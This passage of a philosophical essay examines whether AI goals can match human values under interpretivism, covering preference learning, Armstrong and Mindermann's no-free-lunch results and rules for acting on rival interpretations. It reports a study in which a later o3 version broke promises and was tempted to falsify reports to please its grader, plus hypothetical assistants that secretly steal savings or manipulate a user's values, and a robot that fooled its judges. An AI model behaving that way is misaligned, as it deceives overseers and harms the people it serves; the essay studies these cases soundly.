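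These constraints exclude the subscription assistant but not every convenient attribution. A bakery could sell the woman at the canteen an assistant that brings cake and say that she values cake. A health insurer could sell her one that brings salad and say that she values health. Neither attribution is absurd, and each company would choose the one that made its product look aligned. Requiring a robust match prevents this, because neither company could then ignore the other attribution.

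Davidson's principles may also make a match too easy to find. He holds that an interpreter has to find broad agreement on basic values before she can make sense of any disagreement. If a difference in values isn't due to ignorance or confusion, he takes it as a sign of bad interpretation. An engineer who applied this to an AI that was knowingly pursuing something people don't want might conclude that the AI had misunderstood them. Davidson was writing about people who understand each other's words and, in his view, therefore already share a way of life. For a system with a very different history, it seems safer to ask, as Lewis does, what that history would make it reasonable to want.

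### Do language models have goals at all?

If an AI has no goals, there is nothing to match with a person's values, so the motivational definition doesn't apply to it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have internal states that represent the world, but leave open whether the models have desires. On the interpretivist account they consider, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. On this account, whether a model has desires depends on whether its behaviour is organised enough for goals to be the best explanation of it.

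Some of the evidence suggests that it is. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. In research that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, GPT-3 tended to make more generous proposals if it had previously played the other role. Coding agents are stronger evidence because they divide a large task into parts, write a plan, test their work and try something else when a step fails.

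Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. A coding agent gets its objective from the user's prompt and may begin each session with no memory of the last. Its behaviour reflects several stages of training and the instructions of developers and users, which might not add up to one coherent set of desires. They think the most serious problem may be instability, since a small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently.

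Some of these reasons are better than others. Employees also take on objectives that someone else has set, and we don't conclude that they have no goals at work. The point about memory is weaker for agents that keep notes between sessions. Instability is a better reason, but anyone who uses the same scheme for both sides has to count it against people as well. People's survey answers about what is important can also change a lot depending on whether they choose from a list or use their own words. If sensitivity to wording shows that a model has no goal, it also casts doubt on some human values.

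Goldstein and Levinstein offer two possible replies to the problem of instability, and each would change what we have to compare. The first is that every session produces a separate agent with its own goals, so the agent playing chess with you today has no interest in the poem you asked for yesterday. In that case a model isn't aligned or misaligned as a whole, and we would have to compare each session's goals with the user's values. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. An assistant whose goal was to please the woman at the canteen would presumably bring her cake when she picked it, so we would again have to ask what she values.

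### When the AI is itself an interpreter

Christiano preferred the de dicto reading of alignment, on which the AI aims to give its principal whatever she values. An assistant with this goal can't choose a lunch until it has formed a view about what the woman values, so it has to interpret her. That makes three attributions:

- the goal that an engineer attributes to the assistant, which is to give her whatever she values;
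- the value that a correct interpretation attributes to her;
- the value that the assistant attributes to her.

If the woman values cake and the assistant thinks she values health, it will bring the wrong lunch while trying to do what she wants, like Christiano's AI with the apples, and it can correct the mistake once it learns of it. But if both accounts of her values are admissible, the assistant has made no mistake to learn about. Even with the goal Christiano asks for, it still has to choose between cake and salad.

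The engineer's attribution also depends on what "values" means to the assistant. If the assistant applies the word to whatever someone picks, then "give her whatever she values" means the same as "give her what she picks", and the assistant belongs in the top row of the table. To match her values on the de dicto reading, an AI needs a good interpretive scheme as well as a good goal. Davidson's claim that interpreters have only their own standards to use applies here too. An AI with unusual standards of what is reasonable would interpret people by those standards, and might attribute strange values to them while sincerely trying to help.

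Suppose the assistant brings salad on a day when the woman picks cake. It may be aiming at her health whether or not she values it, or it may be aiming at whatever she values and believe that she values health. An engineer could find out which by convincing the assistant that she values cake and seeing whether it still brings salad.

### Telling two goals apart

Højmark and colleagues used this method when they trained copies of OpenAI's o3 to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership prefer. Pleasing the grader and serving the developers lead to different behaviour only if the model believes the two disagree.

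Telling a model what its grader wants is sometimes enough to change its answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion article, describes asking a model for a random odd number while a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. But a capable model may suspect that such a message is a test, so the team used made-up training documents instead. These documents described what each party wanted, not how AI models behave.

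Changing only one belief would not have been enough. Suppose a model learns that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts writing them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it wrote them. The team therefore set the grader against a second party in every copy.

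In the promise-breaking task, different goals lead to different predictions:

| Goal attributed to the model | Breaks its promise if the grader wants the task finished and the leadership wants honesty | Breaks its promise if the preferences are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Please the grader | Often | Rarely |
| Do what the leadership wants | Rarely | Often |
| Keep its word whatever anyone wants | Rarely | Rarely |
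| **Result for the earlier version** | 40% | 24% |
| **Result for the later version** | 87% | 9% |

The team's measure is the difference between the first rate and the second, which is 16 percentage points for the earlier version and 78 for the later one. The difference would be negative for a model that followed the leadership. The later version's behaviour fits the goal of pleasing the grader much better than either alternative. In another task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, the difference was again small for the earlier version and large for the later one.

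To test other explanations, such as the later version having absorbed the documents better, the team also looked at harmless coding style choices, like single or double quotation marks, and set users, the leadership and EU law against each other as well as against the grader. During training, the models sided more and more with the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, though better absorption should have widened them too.

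The team also tried the method on models whose goals they thought they knew, having trained each one to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team blames the training, since this model started out favouring the grader and learned to please users less thoroughly than the other models learned their goals. This is plausible, but it also shows that we can't establish a model's goal just from knowing what it was trained to do.

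The experiment is consistent with several accounts of the later version's goals. It may want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish these. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself, and carry different risks. Further experiments could distinguish some of these accounts if the accounts predict different behaviour under some set of beliefs.

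We could try something similar with the woman at the canteen. If we convinced her that salad is no healthier than cake and she stopped eating salad, we would have good evidence that she had been choosing it for her health. But we still wouldn't know whether the seven cakes were lapses, because someone who values cake and makes an occasional concession to her health would stop eating salad too.

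## Whether interpretivism undermines motivational alignment

If no fact settles whether the woman at the canteen values cake or her health, then no fact seems to settle whether an assistant that brings her cake is aligned with her. Someone could generalise from this case and argue that interpretivists can't believe in motivational alignment at all:

1. An AI is motivationally aligned with a person if its goals match her values.
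2. There is a fact about whether they match only if it is determinate what the goals are and what the values are.
3. If interpretivism is true, this is not determinate.
4. So if interpretivism is true, there is no fact about whether any AI is aligned with anyone.

The conclusion follows from the premises. An interpretivist could accept it and give up the motivational definition. Someone who is surer about alignment than about the philosophy of mind could instead argue that interpretivism must be false, because some possible AIs would plainly be misaligned with everyone. Neither response is necessary if one of the premises is wrong.

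The first premise restates the motivational definition, and the argument applies whether that definition is read de re or de dicto. The two premises about determinacy are easier to question.

### Matching without exact values

Many statements about things without exact boundaries are still true. Nobody can say to the nearest metre where Ben Nevis ends, but London is definitely not on it, because every reasonable way of drawing the boundary leaves London out.

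Something similar can be true of goals and values. Suppose Jones thinks Ella's dinners are lapses, Brown thinks she also values hospitality, and the two have interpreted her equally well. Ella tries two AI assistants in turn. Both pay her rent on time and block fraudulent payments, and nothing in their records distinguishes them.

The first assistant aims to get her a flat as soon as possible. The second aims to make money for the company that built it, and has looked after her account only because unhappy customers leave. Engineers have tested how each assistant acts under different beliefs, and they predict that the two will diverge:

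| Decision | What Ella wants, according to Jones | What Ella wants, according to Brown | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay the rent | Pay | Pay | Pays | Pays |
| Whether to send her savings to the company, if she would never find out | Don't send | Don't send | Doesn't send | Sends |
| Whether to move her to a cheap town far from her friends, if the company would earn a commission | Move | Don't move | Moves her | Moves her |

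The second assistant would steal Ella's savings, and neither Jones nor Brown thinks she wants that, so it is misaligned with her whether or not she values hospitality. The first assistant is closer to being aligned, because on either interpretation it does what she wants whenever the second does, and it doesn't steal from her.

The goals don't have to be exact either. The second assistant may want the company to have money, or it may want the company's approval. Either way, it is misaligned if it would take her savings.

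The second premise is therefore false as it stands. Its defender could reply that an AI is aligned without qualification only if its goals match a person's values in every situation, including ones nobody has imagined, and that admissible interpretations of a person will nearly always disagree about some of these situations. This seems right. The first assistant isn't aligned with Ella without qualification, and perhaps no AI could be. But this conclusion is much weaker than the original one, and developers can still find out a lot, including whether their assistant would steal.

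### Does interpretivism make values indeterminate?

Interpretivism defines a person's values as whatever an ideal interpreter would attribute to them, which doesn't imply that those values are indeterminate. In many cases the interpreter will have no doubt. Byrne thinks that when the rules seem to allow the interpreter either to attribute a belief to someone or not, she would say it is indeterminate whether the person has it. Because she judges indeterminacy case by case, the third premise needs evidence that a given person is an indeterminate case.

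The essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further and denies that "Agent A has preferences R" is ever a fact about the world. It says we take a "preference stance" towards someone to work out what would satisfy her, whereas we take Dennett's intentional stance to predict her. Evolution has equipped people to model others on themselves, so they take the preference stance towards each other instinctively and in much the same way, which makes preferences feel like part of the world. "Thor is angry" feels like a simple explanation of lightning for the same reason, although anger is far more complicated than electromagnetism. The essay describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that predicts human behaviour perfectly and still concludes that humans are fully rational, and says this AI "would not be wrong".

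It would make no false predictions about what people will do, and Armstrong and Mindermann's results suggest that its account could be about as simple as any other. But most interpretivists also require interpretations to meet other standards. An interpreter who concluded that everyone who slips on ice wanted to fall would break Lewis's principles of humanity, and Davidson's principle of charity would also count against her conclusion. The essay gives good reasons to think that preferences depend on a stance, which interpretivists already believe, but it doesn't show that all stances are equally correct.

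Dennett holds that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success is an objective matter. He tells his audience that they could treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that it would, and they chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, the stance gives us predictions that we couldn't get in any other practical way.

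Dennett treats ties between interpretations similarly. He thinks that sometimes there is no fact about exactly what someone believes or wants, but that there is an objective fact about when and why this happens. He allows that two cultures with different interests might attribute different desires to the same person, and says that how well each culture's interpretation predicted her would be a further fact.

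If he is right, there is a correct answer to whether Ella's values settle what to do about the town, even if that answer is no. Engineers might get it wrong by declaring a tie between Jones and Brown when a month in the town would have shown that she couldn't bear to live there. It is then also a matter of fact whether an AI's goals match her values on every admissible interpretation, on some, or on none.

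This defence works only if something settles which interpretations are admissible. Dennett relies mainly on predictive success, which won't help if Jones and Brown make the same predictions and disagree only about which of Ella's actions are mistakes. If Curry's relativism about belief extends to values, we can still say that an AI matches Ella relative to Jones's model but not relative to Brown's. But the engineers still wouldn't know whether to let the assistant move her.

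Realists may also have to accept some indeterminacy. Curry contrasts interpretivists with functionalists, who identify a belief with a state that plays a certain role in a person's cognitive system. A functionalist can allow that a person's beliefs are sometimes vague, or that her mind contains conflicting fragments, as long as this is true from every accurate point of view. Similarly, a realist might find that one part of Ella's mind wants the flat, another wants the dinners, and nothing ranks them. So if indeterminate values ruled out motivational alignment, many realists would have to give it up too.

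### Moving the difficulty

A better conclusion is that an AI can still be aligned or misaligned with a person if interpretivism is true, but learning more about her is only part of finding out which. Developers also have to justify the normative assumptions they use to separate her values from her mistakes. We can call this the relocation thesis because, on this view, some of the work shifts from learning about the person to justifying those assumptions.

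They can still discover what Ella does, what she believes about the price of flats, when she regrets a dinner, and what an assistant would do with her savings. But they can't discover in this way whether the morning after a dinner is a good time to ask her what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reasonable way of dividing a person's behaviour into values and mistakes also carries information about whoever made the division, including their culture, their personality and even how someone phrased the question to them. They still see "no reason for despair", and hope that a few assumptions about how people plan and what they want will let an observer infer the rest from data.

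They also describe a case in which a great deal depends on these assumptions. Machine learning systems can already influence people with manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people like the products. Imagine an extreme version, in which an assistant can either leave Ella as she is or change her so that she single-mindedly pursues some new goal of its choosing. Three accounts fit everything she would do in either case:

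- She is rational throughout, and her values include pursuing the new goal if the assistant changes her.
- Her values include that too, but the change destroyed her rationality, and she pursues the right goal by coincidence.
- Her values are the same as ever, and the assistant has overridden them.

Most people would give the last account, but Ella's behaviour can't show that it is correct. Giving the other accounts a low probability may not protect her either. Suppose that her life is worth 10 to her if the assistant leaves her alone. The assistant could instead make her want only to play a free game on her phone. If this counts as a real change in her values, her new life is worth 500, because the new desire is so easy to satisfy. If it doesn't, her new life is worth 6. An assistant that thinks there is only a 1% chance that the change counts will calculate

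0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 6 = 10.94,

which is more than 10, so it will change her. To stop this, its developers would have to exclude such changes altogether or limit how much an unlikely account can contribute.

Armstrong and Mindermann also note that their definition has no natural default, so an assistant counts as overriding an irrational person's values even if it merely fails to make her rational. They admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture ideas like self-determination. Anyone who wants an assistant to respect Ella's control over her own life has to add that as a further assumption and defend it.

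### Can anyone justify the assumptions?

The obvious worry about the relocation thesis is that it replaces one hard problem with another just as hard. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how much developers would have to supply.

On the optimistic view, an algorithm needs only a few labelled examples, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", to generalise to roughly the right idea of a preference. It can then learn much more from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, because the labelled examples let it treat these texts as information about what people want, not only as more human behaviour to predict.

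On the pessimistic view, preferences, beliefs and biases are too tangled for an algorithm to tell apart using a few labelled examples. The brain often reuses the same machinery for different purposes, as when moral preferences about purity draw on disgust. Anchoring, which most people call a bias, is formally very close to a matter of taste. Developers could correct the algorithm's errors by adding more examples, but it would go wrong again on cases unlike the ones they had labelled.

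Armstrong also raises a problem of circularity. His example is a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Readers interpret this ranking by asking whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and whether the saying applies today, using what they already know about preferences, beliefs and biases. An algorithm could try to copy this skill from people, but it would first have to work out which part of human thinking the skill is. Armstrong concludes that there may be no principled way to find the human theory of mind without starting from it. Greater intelligence would not help, just as it would not help an image classifier trained on wrongly labelled examples.

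Language models have since made the optimistic view more plausible in one respect. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing can usually tell a bias from a preference about as well as its readers can, without anyone writing out the rules. But because it learned from people who disagree, it can explain Jones's and Brown's views of Ella equally well, and its explanations give nobody a reason to prefer one view over the other.

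Copying human judgement also doesn't justify it. Suppose a developer assumes that what Ella says when calm counts for more than what she does with friends. If he defends this by saying that Ella would agree, he needs an interpretation of Ella to know whether she would. If he says instead that calm judgements are wiser, he is making a claim about how people should live. Philosophers have long argued about such claims, and some think no answer is correct.

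This is a serious objection to anyone who presents the relocation thesis as reassuring. But it doesn't show that there are no facts about alignment, because some assumptions are beyond serious dispute. We can defend the assumption that Ella doesn't want an assistant to steal her savings without a complete theory of the good life. Where the assumptions are disputed and none is correct, there will be no fact about whether an assistant that relies on one of them is aligned with her. The developers will still have to choose an assumption, and they won't be able to settle the choice by collecting more data about Ella.

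### The realist's reply

A realist can say that all these difficulties concern what observers can find out. A safe still has a definite combination even if its owner has lost it. On this view, either Jones or Brown is right about Ella.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is compatible with this reply. But by itself the reply makes things worse for developers, because an AI could be misaligned with someone without anyone ever being able to tell. To make values discoverable, the realist has to add evidence other than behaviour and a theory of what makes an inner state a value.

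The poker example shows how the two would work together. Armstrong and Mindermann write out a short program for each of Alice's possible aims, winning Bob's money and flattering him by losing. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if the chance is above a half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and calls if the chance is below a half. We can work out what each program does in other hands:

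| Alice's cards | Bob's manner | Program that goes by the cards | Program that goes by Bob's manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Confident | Calls | Calls |
| Strong | Hesitant | Calls | Folds |
| Weak | Confident | Folds | Calls |
| Weak | Hesitant | Folds | Folds |

If Alice has played only hands like those in the top and bottom rows, her record fits both programs. Anyone who could read the program in her head would know which one she was running and, it seems, what she wants.

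But this assumes the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the number the second program calculates from Bob's manner is really Bob's chance of winning. Then the program plays to win, and Alice believes that confident players are usually bluffing. The code and her behaviour are the same as before. A brain has no named variables, so the realist needs a way to tell what its states stand for.

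Chalmers surveys theories that try to explain what a system's states represent. Many of them use two principles. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about, and the second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. For desires, the usual version of the second principle is that a system wants whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. This doesn't settle what Alice wants, because we can attribute different desires to her as long as we also attribute different beliefs to compensate. The first principle can do better. If the number tends to be high in hands that Alice would win, it represents her own chance of winning, and a program that calls when the number is low is trying to lose.

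Some theories rely on correlations in the present environment, and others on correlations in the environment where the system evolved or learned. If Alice learned poker from relatives who always bluffed and now plays against people who never do, the first kind of theory implies that she is trying to lose, and the second that she is trying to win. Chalmers adds that the information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts (hospitality is one), while theories based on use often leave much indeterminate. He thinks nobody has anything close to a complete theory.

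As Armstrong and Mindermann note, a realist who used evolution to decide what people want would also need human goals to roughly match what evolution selects for. They certainly don't, since many people who use contraception are not making a mistake.

The realist also needs there to be something definite to find. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain. According to Dennett, Fodor explains the patterns in our behaviour by a hidden process where the pattern is perfectly clean and errors are added afterwards. Dennett made his pictures of black bars and scattered dots this way, but then made a similar one by another method. He started with dots that thinned out gradually around five centres, then repeatedly picked a small group of neighbouring dots and gave them all the majority's colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, though nothing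 in the process specified where the edges should be.

If Ella's mind works like the first process, a good enough neuroscientist could find a list of her values and check whether hospitality is on it. If it works like the second, her behaviour can show the same patterns without any such list. Nobody knows yet which is closer to the truth, and the answer may be different for thirst than for hospitality. Until then, a realist who wants to help Ella has to rely on the same kinds of assumptions as an interpretivist, but will call them hypotheses about her and hope that later science confirms them.

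### Realism about one side only

Some people are realists about human values and interpretivists about the goals of AI systems. This is a natural position for anyone who thinks that real desires involve conscious feelings. *AI Wellbeing* accepts that if desires do involve such feelings and AI systems can't be conscious, then AI systems seem to have no desires. But it also gives a reason to doubt that desires involve conscious feelings. If advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether their minds had the right structure for consciousness.

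Motivational alignment works reasonably well on this mixed view. There is a fact about what Ella values, and developers have to check that every good interpretation of the assistant gives it a goal that matches her values. Where those interpretations differ, developers can often run another test. Finding out what Ella values is still difficult, but the difficulty comes from developers' ignorance of that fact.

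There is also a case for the reverse combination, realism about some of an AI system's goals and interpretivism about human values, though it sounds odd. Chalmers observes that researchers can know nearly everything about the computations inside an AI system and can find out what it would do under many different conditions. Nobody has such knowledge of a human brain. Programmers also write some goals directly into a system, such as the function that a traditional chess program uses to score positions. If this combination is right, developers might know exactly what an assistant aims at and still have no answer about whether it is aligned with Ella, because all the remaining indeterminacy would be in her values.

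Both mixed positions have to explain why people and machines should be treated differently. If the best interpretation of an AI is enough to give it a goal, a critic will ask why the same isn't enough for a person. Machines being easier to inspect isn't a good enough reason, since that affects only what we can find out about them.

Curry distinguishes the attitudes that people attribute to one another in daily life, which depend on interpretation, from the cognitive states that drive a system's behaviour, which don't. Both people and machines could have such cognitive states. This distinction may help with alignment, because it would allow an engineer to study the states that drive an assistant while relying on ordinary attributions to say what matters to Ella. The engineer would be a realist about the assistant's states and an interpretivist about Ella's values. But to compare those states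 with Ella's values, the engineer would still need to describe both in the same terms.

### Is motive still different from behaviour?

Interpretivism holds that an AI's goals are just the best interpretation of what it does. Whether this makes the motivational definition of alignment the same as the behavioural one depends on whether behaviour includes what an AI would do in other circumstances. Ella's two assistants have done the same things so far, but one of them would take her savings if it could get away with it, so they have different goals on any sensible interpretation. For an interpretivist, as for a realist, a record of good behaviour is not enough to make an AI aligned.

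The two views differ over a pair of AIs that would behave identically in every possible circumstance. A realist can say that one of them secretly wants something different. Dennett and Davidson would deny it, since they think an interpreter never needs to examine an agent's inner workings. Other interpretivists could disagree with them because, as Byrne notes, an interpreter could take inner facts into account if they are relevant. But since the two AIs would never behave differently, it makes little difference to anyone's safety which one is in use.

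Dennett gives a good reason for developers to talk about an AI's goals, even if they accept the behavioural definition, and not just list what it would do in each situation. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and foresee every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. If that is all they see, they miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A human who overhears a woman's side of a phone call, telling her husband to buy some wine on the way home, can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with a bottle in it, without knowing anything about the traffic.

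In the same way, an engineer who knows that the second assistant is working for its maker can predict that it will also hide its fees and steer Ella away from cheaper banks, even though it has never done either.

Goals also matter when developers change an AI. Suppose a third assistant keeps losing Ella's money on bad investments. Its losses could mean that it is trying to make her rich but misjudging the market, or that it is trying to make her poor and judging the market well. If its developers give it better information about the market, we would expect it to start making money in the first case and to lose money faster in the second.

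## Choosing an interpretation of the people an AI serves

AI assistants have to interpret people now, before anyone settles whether Ella values the dinners she gives while saving for a flat. So do the programs that fit reward functions to human feedback. These programs need a rule that connects what people choose with what they value, and most developers use the same rule.

### The formula behind preference learning

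The rule is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write in its general form. The chance that someone picks an option is proportional to exp(br), where r is the option's reward and b, as before, is her reliability. If A and B are the only options, their chances must add up to 1, so

P(A) = exp(br_A) / (exp(br_A) + exp(br_B)).

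Dividing the top and bottom by exp(br_A) gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r_A − r_B))).

This is the formula for the woman at the canteen, with r_A − r_B in place of D. The chance of preferring A is 50% when the rewards are equal. It rises to 73% when b times the difference is 1, and to 88% when that product is 2.

To find the rewards, the program looks for the numbers that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If people chose A in k out of n comparisons with B, it maximises

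k log P(A) + (n − k) log(1 − P(A)),

which is largest when P(A) = k/n. So whichever option people chose more often gets the higher reward, and the other choices count as slips.

According to the formula, these slips depend only on the difference in reward, not on the time of day or the order or wording of the options. If someone prefers A on Monday and B on Tuesday, then under the formula the change is due to chance, as if she had tossed a biased coin twice. Because developers assume that b is positive, she must choose the better option more than half the time, so a choice she makes most of the time can't count as a mistake.

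Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, so disagreements between them also become noise. If 70 people out of 100 prefer the shorter of two answers, the program learns the same rewards as it would from one person who chose the shorter answer 70% of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling comparisons like this is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting method in which an option gets a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

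### When the error is not random

Suppose an assistant learns what Ella looks for in a savings account by showing her pairs of accounts. She cares only about how much money an account will leave her with at the end of the year. But the banks put their fees in small print, and she usually compares only the advertised interest.

| Account | Advertised interest | Fee | What she would gain | Learned reward |
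|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | £60 | £0 | £60 | 0 |
| Plus | £80 | £40 | £40 | 1 |
| Premium | £100 | £80 | £20 | 2 |

Say she picks Plus over Plain 73% of the time, Premium over Plus 73% of the time, and Premium over Plain 88% of the time. With b set to 1, rewards of 0 for Plain, 1 for Plus and 2 for Premium reproduce all three figures, but they rank the accounts in the reverse of the order she wants. The program counts her choices of the lower-fee account as slips, though they were the only choices that served her. More comparisons of the same kind would only increase the statistical confidence in this ranking. An assistant that relied on these rewards would put her savings in Premium, which would earn her £40 less than Plain.

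A developer who noticed the problem could print the fees in bold, or use a planner in which people overlook small print. This is an easy case because nobody doubts what Ella wants from a savings account. But the data would fit equally well if she simply enjoyed having a Premium account, so the correction must come from the developer's assumption about what she wants.

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner mentions a real case in *Goodhart: Endgame*. People were judging a robot's attempts to pick up a ball in order to train it, and it fooled them by putting its hand between the camera and the ball. The judges' errors were systematic, because from that angle a hand in front of the ball looked like a hand holding it.

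Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that developers can fix such problems by listing known biases, because the list may omit important ones. They prefer to model people as making sensible use of limited time and attention. On such a model, Ella skips the small print because reading it takes effort. This plausibly explains her choice of account, but it doesn't settle whether her dinners are also a shortcut.

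### Combining a person's preferences

After proving the no-free-lunch theorem with Mindermann, Stuart Armstrong wrote a research agenda for building a single utility function from a person's many preferences. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI would do most of the work of inferring preferences, but people would have to supply the right assumptions and definitions, and the right method for combining the preferences.

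Armstrong starts with "partial preferences". *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes these as simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. For example, someone might imagine being rich and being poor, with everything else the same, and prefer being rich. Armstrong's normative assumption is that these mental comparisons are the person's preferences. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only behaviour.

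An AI could find partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, or by working out how the person would answer them. The questions have to be short because a long conversation can create preferences that she didn't have. The AI would then weight each preference by its strength, adjust the weights according to her preferences about her own preferences, and add up the weighted preferences.

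Suppose Ella gives a weight of 5 to dinner with her friends and 4 to getting the flat a month sooner, but she would also like to be someone who sticks to her plans. The flat outweighs the dinner if that wish lowers the dinner's weight to 3, but not if it lowers it only to 4.5. So the result depends on how much influence the designers give to preferences about preferences. Armstrong hopes that such choices won't matter much, and that any reasonable method will at least avoid disasters. His example of a disaster is an AI that ends all close relationships because they are sometimes painful. Anyone can see that most people's preferences are against this, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. This is a fair reply about disasters, but it doesn't help an AI choose between Ella's dinner and getting the flat sooner.

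One reader objected that a utility function has to rank every possible future, while people's mental models cover only familiar ones. The reader valued conscious experience but couldn't tell which physical systems have it, so he couldn't say what his preference implied about unfamiliar systems. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet solve this. He has since worked on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to new situations, such as deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog (AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). But people can reasonably extend a concept in more than one way, and this is presumably true of "hospitality" too.

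### Doing without true values

Steiner thinks it is a mistake to look for a person's true values at all. He starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. In one of his examples, trainers reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring in, and the dolphins learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. Many researchers fear a similar failure in an AI that has learned a close approximation of human values. If it pursues the approximation hard enough, it may reach situations where the approximation no longer matches the true values.

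Steiner replies that people have no set of true values that the approximation could fail to match. People are physical systems, and several different accounts of what a person wants can be acceptable models of the same system. We can compare these accounts only with each other. He adds that we needn't combine them as if we were unsure which was true, and that it would be a mistake to give Jones's and Brown's accounts of Ella a 50% chance each of being true.

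Steiner wants an AI to learn how people want to be interpreted. Ella might object to anyone who judged her by her bank statements alone, or might ask people to go by what she says when she is calm. Steiner's normative assumption is that wishes like these have authority and need no deep justification. He also wants the AI to be cautious about creating situations so strange that different accounts of people's values no longer work, because he doesn't think there is a hidden ideal world to find there.

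Steiner accepts that the proposal is circular, since an AI has to interpret Ella to find out how she wants to be interpreted. The circularity would do little harm if every sensible starting point led to the same account of her, but different starting points might lead to different accounts. An AI that began with Jones's account would take Ella's regret the morning after a dinner as a request to be judged by her calmer moments, while one that began with Brown's would attribute it to tiredness. The problems Steiner says he hasn't solved include how to elicit wishes about interpretation and how to let them change the AI's method.

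A reader of Steiner's essay noted that the future always differs from the past, especially if AI systems invent new technologies, so sometimes every option is unfamiliar. Steiner would trust a well-designed AI to look at the strangest situations and avoid them, which helps when there is a familiar option to choose instead.

### Acting where the interpretations agree

If Jones's and Brown's accounts of Ella are both admissible, an assistant could restrict itself to actions that are good on both. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define a rule of this kind. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

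EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ,

where each θ stands for a reward function and EU_θ is the total reward that it leads us to expect. In their work, the reward functions belong to the different people someone might become. But the rule can also be applied to rival interpretations of one person, as in this table with made-up numbers, where doing nothing counts as 0.

| Action | Value according to Jones | Value according to Brown | Average |
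|---|---|---|---|
| Block a fraudulent payment | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Find cheaper ingredients for her dinners | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Hide her bank card before the weekend | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Move her to a cheap town far from her friends | 10 | −6 | 2 |

The rule allows the assistant to block the payment and find the ingredients. An assistant that followed the average would also hide her card and, if she let it, move her to the town.

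The main objection is that the rule is too cautious. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings it leaves the AI nothing to do, and adding interpretations can only remove options. If the assistant also had to satisfy Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed interpretation, on which Ella wants to lose her money, it couldn't even block the fraudulent payment. So somebody has to decide which interpretations count, and that decision is the rule's normative assumption. Somebody also has to decide what "doing nothing" means. If Ella has told the assistant to pay her rent every month, it would be odd to call leaving it unpaid "doing nothing".

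Carroll and colleagues answer that if no action passes the test, developers should reconsider whether to build the system. That is good advice for a new product but less useful for an assistant that already manages Ella's money. For that assistant, the rule works best as a way to decide when to stop and ask her.

### Asking the person

An assistant that asks Ella about the town assumes her answer has authority. But her answer may depend on when the assistant asks, and the question may change what she wants.

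But asking can be worthwhile even when there is no settled value to discover. Whether to move is Ella's decision, since people generally have a right to decide such things about their own lives. On this view, the assistant asks for her permission, and doesn't have to treat her answer as evidence of a value she had all along.

This reply works only if the assistant doesn't use its choice of question to get the answer it wants. If it can predict what Ella will say on each day, it can decide where she lives by choosing when to ask. It could ask her on several days and wait for a stable answer, though that takes time and attention. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, points to another drawback: people who have to confirm every trivial action may get into the habit of confirming everything.

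### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop using a person's preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people form their preferences from their values and reasons, often under social influence, and that these preferences can change or fail to rank some options at all. An AI should instead meet the standards that suit its role. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest that it should

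- not presume to be certain of what someone wants, or assume that a preference in one setting carries over to another;
- recognise that some choices are hard, and help the person make an informed choice without deciding which option is best;
- respect her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and let them develop without manipulating her;
- respect other people, and if necessary refuse to harm them.

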